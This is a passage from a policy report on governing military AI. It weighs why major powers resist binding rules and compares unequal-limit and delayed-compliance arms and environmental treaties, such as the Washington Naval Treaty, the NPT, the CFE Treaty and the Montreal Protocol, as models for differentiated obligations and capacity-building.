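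- Staff should be able to audit how a system was built, and operators should have enough training to understand its limits.
- Senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", including weapons.
- Commanders should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The Declaration has no inspections, deadlines or penalties. The February version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised version omits it. Words such as "appropriate" give every government some discretion. An army with two AI systems can meet the oversight duty with a small committee, whereas the Pentagon needs a large bureaucracy.

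Nearly 60 governments had endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2024. They included South Korea, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic states, which face serious threats, and Malawi and Liberia, which have very little military AI. A single list of commitments attracted states with very different capabilities and security environments. The Declaration's weakness may have helped, because states give up almost nothing by endorsing it and a rival gains little by ignoring it.

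China, Russia and India did not endorse the Declaration. China and Russia had an obvious reason to avoid a text that their main rival had written and promoted, whatever its content. India has generally preferred forums in which it has a veto. The Declaration gained wide support, but not from most of the military powers whose restraint would matter most to other states.

Governments that had endorsed the Declaration met near Washington in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has not publicly announced that it is withdrawing its endorsement, but it has shown little sign of promoting the Declaration. Its vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI and its refusal to sign the Pathways suggest that the project is no longer a priority. The administration still argued for a non-binding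 text on autonomous weapons in November 2026, so it has not rejected voluntary rules altogether.

This uncertainty is a drawback of voluntary commitments. Unlike a member of the mine ban treaty, a government that endorsed the Declaration can abandon it immediately, without giving notice or reasons.

### Weighing the explanations

Differences in threat explain some of the caution in these talks. They help explain why South Korea and Japan want all major powers inside any agreement. But threatened governments have taken opposite positions. Norway favours negotiations on autonomous weapons although it borders Russia. Pakistan wants a binding protocol, while India, on the other side of the same hostile border, wants more deliberation. The United States has no hostile neighbour but resists binding rules as firmly as Russia, which is at war, so security environment alone can't explain why both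 governments take that position.

A lack of capability explains even less of the opposition. African parties to the CCW called for negotiations, and Malawi and Liberia accepted the Declaration's technical commitments. Limited resources are more likely to keep states from attending talks. Germany gave €50,000 in 2026 to a programme that helps poorer states attend CCW meetings, and South Africa hoped for stronger African participation. High capability explains the resistance better, but not fully. France has advanced armed forces, yet it said that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

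The best single explanation for the leading powers' resistance to binding rules is that they want freedom of action. An Associated Press story published by ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want a "freer hand" to develop these weapons. The US preference for a text that states can easily revise fits this account, as does Russia's demand to choose its own forms of control. In the acceptance condition, a leading power may judge b to be low because mutual restraint takes away an advantage it expects to keep. Neither better verification nor help with costs would change this.

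A government's wish to keep its lead is hard to separate from fear. Russia describes its freedom to develop weapons as a legitimate defence interest, and US officials worry about falling behind China. One way to tell the motives apart would be to offer a treaty with strong verification that every major rival had agreed to join. A government that had refused mainly out of fear should then be more willing to join, while one that wanted to keep its lead would still refuse. Nobody has made such an offer for autonomous weapons, and doing so would be difficult because software is hard to verify.

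The consensus rule let a small minority block a negotiating mandate in the CCW, but it doesn't explain why that minority objected or why REAIM declined, since no state had a veto there. Without the rule, the seven states might have won their mandate, but the United States and Russia might still have stayed out of the resulting protocol.

Changes of government explain much of what happened to the voluntary texts. The United States wrote the Declaration and endorsed the Blueprint under President Biden, then stayed out of the Pathways under President Trump. Its capabilities and security environment did not change enough in 17 months to explain the reversal. But the Biden administration also preferred voluntary commitments to a treaty on autonomous weapons, so US resistance to binding rules predates the current government. Russia's opposition has been stable.

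A new US president might revive the voluntary texts, but will not take office until January 2029. The experts in Geneva are due to make their recommendation on a binding protocol before then, in 2028.

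## What happened when arms treaties set different limits for different states?

The texts discussed at the CCW, at REAIM and under the Political Declaration set the same expectations for every state, and none caps any state's forces. Three older arms treaties set unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed some of its five parties larger navies than others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons, which all other parties had to renounce. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) of 1990 gave two alliances equal overall limits but restricted where some countries could keep their tanks.

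### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that they could barely afford. They met in Washington in November 1921, with France and Italy, and signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. It applied mainly to capital ships, which were warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these ceilings:

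| State | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The five powers abandoned their building programmes and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. They had six months from the treaty's entry into force to disable most of their surplus ships and 18 months to finish scrapping them. No power's capital ships could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, so Japan had to accept fewer battleships than the United States but not weaker ones.

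Japan had good reasons to accept a lower naval limit than the United States. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The American economy was also far larger than Japan's, so an unlimited race would probably have left Japan with a fleet less than three fifths the size of the American one.

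Japan also received compensation. In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in certain Pacific territories or enlarge the repair facilities there. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. It also covered Japanese territories such as Taiwan and the Kuril Islands, but not Japan's main islands.

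The freeze mattered because a fleet gets weaker as it moves away from its base. Naval planners used a rule of thumb that it lost about a tenth of its strength for every thousand miles. Hawaii is roughly 3,400 nautical miles from Tokyo, so an American fleet that left there with a strength of 5 would arrive with about 3.3, close to Japan's 3. From a fully equipped base in the Philippines, about 1,600 miles away, it would arrive with 4.2. Combined with the freeze, the ratio gave Japan a fair chance of defending its own waters, even though the ratio itself looked humiliating.

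The treaty had no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it started and finished a replacement ship, and report the ship's weight and dimensions. A battleship was hard to hide because it took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, but it was easier to lie about weight. The negotiators had defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, yet Italy and Japan later built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit and under-reported their weight.

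The rivalry also moved to ships whose total numbers the 1922 treaty didn't cap. A conference on cruisers and smaller ships failed in 1927, and the United States, Britain and Japan didn't agree on limits until 1930, in London. By then a group of Japanese officers around Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed the 1922 ratio from the start, wanted a fleet equal to the American one. Their influence grew after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. At talks in 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the main navies, and Britain and the United States refused.

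Under Article XXI of the Washington Naval Treaty, a government could call a conference if it believed that changed circumstances had materially affected its security, but any amendment needed mutual agreement. Japan could therefore improve its rank only if the two states with higher limits consented. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. Because one state's withdrawal ended the treaty for every member, the limits on all five navies lapsed at the end of 1936.

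The treaty had held down battleship building for more than 13 years. Its ratio gave Japanese nationalists a grievance that was easy to explain, but a ratio more favorable to Japan probably would not have saved the treaty. Japan's government had turned to conquest in China, and permission to build a larger fleet would not have given it what it wanted there.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. A state that has nuclear weapons can disarm and join as a non-nuclear-weapon state, as South Africa did in 1991, but no other state can gain nuclear-weapon status under the treaty.

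In exchange, the five promise under Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and every party may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Most governments had a further reason to join, since a state without the bomb is safer if its neighbours have none either. US allies such as West Germany and Japan could also count on American weapons to protect them.

Inspections are also unequal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for the nuclear material of states without nuclear weapons to make sure none of it goes into weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept such inspections, and no inspector checks whether they are disarming, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to the agency.

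India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff for recognized nuclear-weapon states. India first exploded a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons while China kept its own. Indian governments have long called the treaty discriminatory. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on civilian trade with countries that don't accept full inspections. India thus got one of the treaty's benefits without joining, though its formal status did not change. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

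Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also resent its unequal limits. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire if the five recognized nuclear states failed to disarm. In 2017 more than 120 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

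On 22 May 2026, the NPT review conference in New York became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international inspection. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names the Iran conflict as the primary cause, and adds that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a decision on improving the review process.

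The division into ranks affected the draft more than the final collapse. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament steps. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut between the first and last drafts, including a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a successor to the expired US-Russian treaty on long-range weapons, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not imply "indefinite possession". References to keeping nuclear weapons under human control were also cut. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the five that they could not assume other states would keep their promises if they neglected their own.

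Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. The treaty's history supports this explanation. Kimball (2026) recalls in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the parties adopted decisions by consensus in 1995, 2000 and 2010. The treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states was the same in those years. China's delegate said similarly in 2026 that arms control does not operate "in a vacuum" and that national security environments affect it.

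Despite the complaints, the NPT has 191 parties and remains in force. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of a bomb programme also helped limit the spread, so the treaty's own effect is hard to measure. Its next serious test may be Iran, where members of parliament debated leaving the treaty in November 2026, according to Euronews (*Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Later that month, the head of the parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided, the Russian parliament's newspaper reported (Парламентская газета, *Fars*, 2026).

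### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

In the late 1980s NATO's planners feared a surprise attack by the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies, which had far more tanks and artillery in Europe. The CFE Treaty, which the members of both alliances signed in November 1990, gave each group the same ceilings between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
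- 20,000 heavy artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

Under the CFE Treaty, no state could hold more than a third of the overall total, which for tanks meant about 13,300. The Warsaw Pact had more weapons than NATO, so it had to destroy more to meet the same ceilings. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* notes that conservatives in the Soviet leadership thought Mikhail Gorbachev had conceded too much, and that officers wanted cuts to navies, where NATO was stronger. Equal limits can still seem unfair to one side, depending on which weapons they cover.

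Further limits depended on location. Four zones centred on Germany limited the number of ground weapons near the old front line. A separate zone covered the northern and southern flanks, including border areas of the Soviet Union, Norway and Turkey, to stop either alliance from moving forces out of central Europe and massing them for an attack from the side.

When the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe entered into force in 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Eight successor states had divided the Soviet allowance, and the flank zone now ran through Russia and Ukraine. Russia considered this unfair because only it and Ukraine had such limits on where they could deploy weapons within their own borders. From 1994, Russia was also fighting in Chechnya, which lay in the southern flank.

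In May 1996 the parties applied the original flank limits to a smaller area and allowed Russia more weapons in the original flank zone, without raising its overall limit. This met only part of Russia's complaint. Russia exceeded even the new flank limits for a time and described the excess as temporary.

Verification was far stricter under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) than under the Washington treaty. States exchanged detailed data every year and carried out about 6,000 inspections by 2008, by one of the Arms Control Association's counts. Estimates of the weapons destroyed range from 50,000 to more than 70,000, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

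In 1999 the parties signed a bigger revision of the treaty, but it never took effect. This adapted treaty would have replaced the two groups' limits with a ceiling for each country and let more states join. Russia ratified it, but NATO members refused to do so until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Meanwhile, NATO admitted Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which were outside the old treaty and could not join it. Arms Control Today records Russia's complaint that these four countries had no limits.

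Russia objected to the treaty's flank zone and to its division of states into two groups, which reflected the Europe of 1990. The overall ceilings had little to do with the dispute, because both sides could have added thousands of weapons without exceeding them. In January 2007 the treaty's NATO members held 61,281 of the weapons it limited, against a ceiling of 101,697, and Russia held 23,266 against a ceiling of 28,216.

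In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, although the treaty, like the mine ban, has no provision for suspension. It stopped accepting inspections and sending detailed data. NATO members went on applying the treaty to Russia for almost four years, hoping it would return. In 2011 they stopped, but kept applying it to the other parties. Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal in June 2023, citing NATO's enlargement, the unratified revision and, apparently, arms deliveries to Ukraine. Its deputy foreign minister also pointed to Finland's entry into NATO.

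Russia's withdrawal from the treaty took effect on 7 November 2023, and the same day NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary. Poland suspended it immediately and reserved the right to leave permanently. Germany's suspension took legal effect only on 8 April 2024, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). Turkey stressed that Europe still needed the treaty's principles. Some members called their suspension reversible if Russia returned or the war in Ukraine was resolved, and several planned to continue inspecting one another to keep their staff in practice.

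No replacement is in sight. European diplomats said in November 2026 that their governments were ready to talk to Russia about limiting missile deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). On 5 December the Russian negotiator Yulia Zhdanova said that talks with the West on conventional arms would not work until they addressed the causes of the security crisis, as the state outlet Sputnik Brasil reported in *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026).

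### Why fixed ranks cause trouble

All three treaties turned a temporary balance of power into law and let the states that benefited from it block changes. Britain and the United States could refuse Japan naval parity. An amendment to the NPT needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states. The adapted CFE Treaty needed ratification by all 30 parties, so NATO members could block it over a dispute about troops in Georgia and Moldova. A state that grew stronger or felt less safe needed its rivals' consent to change its terms, and if they refused, it could only leave the treaty or stay out.

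A treaty with fixed ranks can still last, though. The NPT has the most unequal rule of the three, yet it has lasted more than half a century. This is most likely because most of its members don't want nuclear weapons, so they give up little by accepting the lower rank. Resentment did the most damage when the state in the lower rank was powerful, had a specific rival in the higher rank and wanted the weapon being limited, as Japan did in 1934 and India did after 1964.

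Several middle powers fit that description for military AI. India would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that denied it systems China was allowed, and Pakistan would object if the treaty ranked India above it. A treaty that listed the leading states of 2026 by name would repeat the NPT's mistake, and military AI spreads much faster than nuclear weapons.

A high rank in the Washington treaty or the NPT was a privilege, so states wanted to move up. Graduated obligations for military AI would reverse that incentive if a high rank meant more tests and more reporting. The strongest complaints would then come from the United States and China, and a government might understate its capabilities to get lighter duties. The old treaties offer little guidance on that problem, because the states they ranked lowest were usually the ones that complained.

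### When compensation works

The Pacific freeze shows that compensation need not be money. It reduced L, the term in the acceptance condition for the loss Japan would suffer if its rivals turned on it. It also took effect at the same time as the rest of the treaty, and Japan could see whether the Americans were building docks in Manila.

The NPT's promise of disarmament, in Article VI, has no deadline and no inspectors. States without the bomb agreed not to build one, and they are still waiting for the disarmament they were promised in return. Ukraine fared even worse. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory and joined the NPT, and Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. Russia broke that pledge 20 years later by annexing Crimea.

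In 1996, by contrast, Russia got a real concession on the flanks. It still suspended the treaty 11 years later, after NATO had moved closer to its borders. Compensation can lose its value when a state's security environment changes. Three treaties are too few to show how much compensation can achieve even under good conditions, but they suggest that a threatened state should get it at the start, in a form the state can check.

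### Where the comparison with software fails

These treaties limited objects that existed in known numbers, and the Washington treaty listed every battleship by name. Military AI has some physical parts, such as drones and their launchers, but counting drones doesn't show what they can do. Unlike tanks, drones can change category overnight, since an army could use a software update to make 1,000 human-steered drones autonomous.

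Deleting software is also less final than sinking a ship. After a navy had sunk a surplus battleship, its rivals could be sure that the ship would never be used in war again. An army that deletes a targeting program can keep a copy on a single disk, and its rivals could not rule that out.

The CFE Treaty's regional limits would be even harder to apply to military AI. A tank a thousand kilometres from the border is less dangerous to a neighbour than one nearby, and moving it closer gives the neighbour time to prepare. But a targeting program can run in a distant data centre, or in another country, and guide an attack at the border within seconds. Regional limits could still cover the weapons that carry out the attack, though not the software that selects the target.

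Military AI can also change faster than battleship fleets did. The Washington treaty treated a capital ship as due for replacement after 20 years and scheduled a conference on new technology about eight years after it took effect. That was a reasonable pace when a battleship took several years to build. A state's stage of AI integration can change within a year, so a treaty's ranking of states could be wrong before enough of them had ratified the treaty.

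Military AI also has no event that would sort states into groups. The NPT's negotiators could use a nuclear explosion as the dividing line because an explosion is hard to hide and a country either has caused one or has not. Armies adopt AI gradually, often starting with commercial software for supplies or office work, so no single day marks when a state becomes a military AI power. Governments would have to choose a threshold, and each would know beforehand which side it would fall on.

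## Can states share one rule but meet it at different times and with help?

The Washington, NPT and CFE treaties gave states different limits. Negotiators can instead write the same final rule for everyone and vary how soon each state must meet it, who pays and who gets help. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Two arms treaties of the 1990s also gave states extra time, and a few programmes now offer help with military AI.

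### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so if only some countries had banned them, emissions from the others could have cancelled out the benefit.

Under the original 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrialized countries had to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Article 5 let a developing country delay each step by ten years if its annual use of the controlled chemicals, weighted by the harm they do to ozone, was below 0.3 kg per person and stayed below that level during the delay. At the time, the United States used more than 1 kg per person, and China and India used far less than 0.1 kg.

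The allowance was still large. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them, so at 0.3 kg per person they could have used around 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986. Neither country joined at first, because they wanted help paying for the substitutes.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end the use of CFCs completely and created the Multilateral Fund, to which industrialized countries contribute. They set aside $240 million for the first three years, including $80 million that depended on China and India joining the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the extra cost of complying. For example, it can pay to convert a refrigerator factory to equipment that doesn't use CFCs, but not to expand the factory. Developing and industrialized countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee,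 and a vote needs a majority in each group.

The parties also linked the deadlines to the funding. If a developing country has taken all practicable steps but still can't comply because the promised help was inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties can't start proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case. If donors don't pay, they may therefore have to wait longer for developing countries to comply.

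Industrialized countries later moved their CFC deadline up to 1996, while developing countries kept theirs of 2010, so the gap became 14 years. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the parties have phased out about 98% of the chemicals it controlled before 2016. In their 2022 assessment, UN-backed scientists expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The fund had approved more than $4 billion in aid by the early 2020s, and its budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million.

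The delay and the fund were only part of why the treaty worked. Chemical companies had found substitutes, and parties restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating from outside the country responsible. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery.

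Even so, sorting countries into developed and developing caused some problems under the Montreal Protocol. Russia did not count as a developing country, missed the 1996 deadline and needed separate aid to close its CFC factories. South Korea and Singapore still count as developing, although both are now rich. When the parties added another family of chemicals in 2016, they split the developing countries into two groups. Most had to freeze their use of these chemicals in 2024, but India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have until 2028.

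### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The Montreal Protocol applied a principle that diplomats later named "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all states share the goal, but rich ones should do more or act sooner. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development justifies this on the grounds that rich countries put more pressure on the environment and have more money and technology to deal with the damage.

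Climate negotiators adopted the principle in the UN's 1992 climate convention and then applied it much more rigidly than the ozone treaty had. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets and no date for getting them. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any such arrangement, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China still had no target when it overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006.

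Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country sets its own target and reports on its progress. A developing country that lacks the capacity to meet a reporting requirement can follow a lighter version, but it has to name the requirement, explain the obstacle and estimate when its reporting will improve. This works better than a fixed list of poor countries, because each exception is specific and has an estimated date for improvement. But flexible terms don't guarantee that a major power will stay. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

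The argument from past damage is weak for military AI because the leading states haven't used up a shared resource, as industrialized countries did with the atmosphere. The argument from capability fits better, since these states have the engineers, test ranges and legal staff that others lack. It supports asking them to pay for training or to act first, but it doesn't show that everyone else should have longer to comply.

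### Deferral in the mine protocol

The CCW's Amended Protocol II, adopted in May 1996, restricts landmines without banning them, partly through technical requirements. Every anti-personnel mine has to contain enough metal to give a detector the same signal as 8 grams of iron, because deminers can hardly find mines made almost entirely of plastic. Anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery have to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 10% may fail to do so. A backup has to deactivate the rest, so that no more than one in a thousand mines still works after 120 days.

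States with large stocks of older mines needed time to modify or replace them. When they joined, they could declare that they would defer these requirements for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998. All deferrals therefore had to end by 3 December 2007 at the latest, so Russia, which joined in 2005, got less than three years. During the deferral, each state had to minimize its use of the older mines "to the extent feasible".

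China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine were among the states that deferred some of the requirements. China later reported that it had destroyed several hundred thousand older mines that didn't meet the standard, and Pakistan said it had made only detectable mines since 1997. The protocol has annual reports but no inspectors, so other governments largely had to trust these accounts.

Pakistan's case also shows that a delay can cover a crisis in which the rule would have mattered most. In December 2001, Pakistan and India came close to war after an attack on India's parliament, and both laid large numbers of mines along their border. Pakistan had deferred the rule requiring mines to be detectable, so it could legally have used its older mines there, though it may not have done so.

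The long deferral helped bring in major military powers that have never joined the mine ban. But many governments and campaigners thought the 1996 protocol far too weak, partly because of the deferral, and their disappointment led directly to the negotiations on that ban, the Ottawa Convention.

### Deadlines for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans all parties from using, producing or possessing chemical weapons. States that already had such weapons got ten years to destroy them, with interim targets of 1% after three years, 20% after five and 45% after seven. They could ask the other parties for an extension of up to five years, which made 29 April 2012 the final date. Five states declared stockpiles in the convention's early years. One of them asked not to be named, but outside experts agree it was South Korea.

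| State | Deadline after any extension | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Russia | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | April 2012 | July 2023 |

The United States, the richest country in the group, finished last, more than 11 years late. It had almost 28,000 tonnes to destroy, and people living near the depots opposed burning the weapons, so the army had to develop other methods for two sites. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and far less money. The United States paid about $1 billion towards one of Russia's destruction plants, and other countries contributed too. Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, also relied on American aid.

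Russia and the United States were clearly going to miss the final deadline, and the parties had no power to extend it again. In December 2011 they voted 101–1, with Iran opposed, to let the work continue under closer reporting. This was sensible because inspectors were watching the destruction around the clock and could see that both countries were continuing it. In July 2023 inspectors confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed, including those of Libya, Iraq and Syria, which joined later.

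The convention has not ended the use of chemical weapons. Syria used them after it joined in 2013, and Britain accused Russia of a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks. But these were breaches of the ban itself, which the extensions did not relax. An extension let a state keep old shells in a guarded depot for a few more years, but never fire them. The mine protocol, by contrast, let states keep using the weapons they had promised to replace.

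### Help with military AI today

Military AI has no counterpart to the Multilateral Fund. Resolution 80/58 calls for cooperation and capacity-building, but lets each state decide whether to provide any help. Argüello points out that the resolution applies international law to a system's whole life cycle, including its sale, purchase and retirement, which gives governments a reason to train the officials who buy AI as well as the officers who use it.

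Most existing programmes consist of meetings. In 2025 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held two webinars and one in-person meeting, which South Korea funded. According to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, the webinars had 205 and 187 attendees, about half of them from governments, and 33 delegates attended the meeting. Participants wanted help with legal reviews, basic testing procedures and procurement. They also thought cooperation should be "respectful of security contexts and levels of AI development", which is close to the clause in the Blueprint. The office was then seeking funding to continue in 2026.

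The office's regional centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD) also ran two briefings for diplomats before the General Assembly's disarmament committee met in October 2025. Its *Regional Briefings on Information and Communications Technologies and Artificial Intelligence* describes the sessions as identical in content. Such briefings can help small delegations follow a debate, but they can't train militaries to test drones.

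The first series of REAIM regional consultations took place in 2024 with Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye as partners, and four of the five meetings began with a day of forecasting exercises, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024). The second series was held in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York in 2025. Participants worked through a fictional scenario in which they had to buy AI systems and then deal with an incident.

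As part of the exercise, they voted on which of ten safeguards mattered most to them as buyers. The table shows the percentage of each region's votes that went to five of those safeguards for AI-enabled electronic warfare equipment, which jams or intercepts signals.

| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
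| Repeated legal reviews | 13.3 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Repeated performance reviews | 12.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 20.8 | 15.2 |
| Independent third-party review | 2.2 | 0 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Full control of maintenance | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| All information from before deployment | 20.7 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 0 | 18.2 |

The shares don't show how many people voted, so small differences mean little. But African participants clearly cared more than European and North American ones about getting the supplier's information and running the system themselves. Afina notes that the second would be difficult, since most participants who wanted to take over maintenance also said they lacked the staff and skills for it. Training could close that gap, though it would take years.

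The evidence that these consultations changed anything comes mostly from the people who took part. African participants reported that many of their countries' AI strategies dated from 2024 and 2025, and credited the first series with raising awareness. Others said REAIM had informed their legal reviews or military guidelines. These reports are plausible, but governments around the world were writing AI strategies in those years, and the African Union adopted a continental strategy in July 2024. Strategies are also only plans, and nobody has compared how well participating and non-participating armies test their systems.

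Afina also records more basic obstacles. Some officials had trouble getting visas or working in English, and governments often moved trained staff to other posts. Participants proposed a UN-led index of each country's needs and progress. With such an index, donors could measure whether their training works, as the ozone treaty's parties could with figures on CFC use.

The largest new programme is the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened in June 2026. It plans to offer research, training and practical guidance, including advice on national strategies and a shared glossary, according to UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in the same publication that the goal was better coordination and stronger capacity, "not a single, unified framework".

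In October the centre added a forum open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. ABC News reports that Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, but said the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers. These include Russia and the United States, which had both voted against resolution 80/58. Governments that reject new rules may still pay for training, perhaps because training restricts nobody. But the amounts may be small. UNIDIR gives no budget for the centre and lists a team of eight besides the director.

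In November 2026 UNIDIR (2026) announced an event to review the centre's first six months. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the centre, the UN dialogues or the consultations, and their total cost is not public. It is too early to expect results from the centre, but the older programmes have reported attendance and opinions rather than their effects.

If a state could postpone its treaty duties until it had received adequate training, as the ozone treaty partly allows, the shortcomings of today's training programmes would give it a good excuse to postpone them indefinitely. Some participants in the REAIM consultations had a related fear, that countries would implement the voluntary texts unevenly and as they pleased, especially because the texts set no "differentiated expectations" for states with and without advanced AI.

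### Why delay is riskier in war

Delayed compliance suited the ozone problem because the states that complied later were using little of what the treaty banned. Ozone damage also builds up gradually from the world's total emissions, so a small country that kept its old refrigerators for ten more years made almost no difference. The harm from military AI is more concentrated. One badly tested system in one town can kill dozens of people, even if the army using it has no other AI.

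A latecomer may also be at war. Suppose a treaty gave new members nine years before they had to test targeting software in local conditions, and a government fighting jihadist groups joined and bought drones the following month. The treaty would let it use software untested in those conditions throughout the war, in villages where armed men and farmers are mixed together. The extra time may therefore do the most harm in the countries that most need it.

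The incentives differ too. A factory that gave up CFCs could usually make the same refrigerator with another chemical, and the fund paid for the change, but an army that gives up an untested drone may have nothing to replace it with. Help with costs also does little to persuade a government whose main reason to refuse is a hostile neighbour.

A rule can still give states more time for duties that don't affect how their armies fight today. If a state publishes its first summary of a weapons review two years late, other governments learn less about its plans, but its soldiers can review the weapon in the meantime. A new party could also have several years to build its own test range, provided it tested each system on a borrowed one before using it in combat. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly extended the time for destroying weapons but never permitted their use.

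### Can training in oversight be kept apart from training in combat?

Ozone aid reduced the supply of ozone-depleting chemicals, but military AI aid can increase the supply of military AI and alarm the recipient's neighbours. Participants in the consultations also worried that AI would spread to armed groups, which can capture equipment or recruit people who know how to use it.

One reply is that donors can teach testing, legal review and procurement without teaching anyone to fight. Argüello proposes a minimum package of this kind, with standard contract clauses, checklists for judging suppliers, forms for reporting incidents and instructions for retiring a system safely. States could use it without revealing their military capabilities. She also suggests starting with voluntary exercises on subjects that aren't sensitive, much as nuclear operators have reviewed one another's safety practices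 for decades.

The reply holds for legal training and contracts, but the distinction weakens as the training becomes more technical. The table gives a rough ranking.

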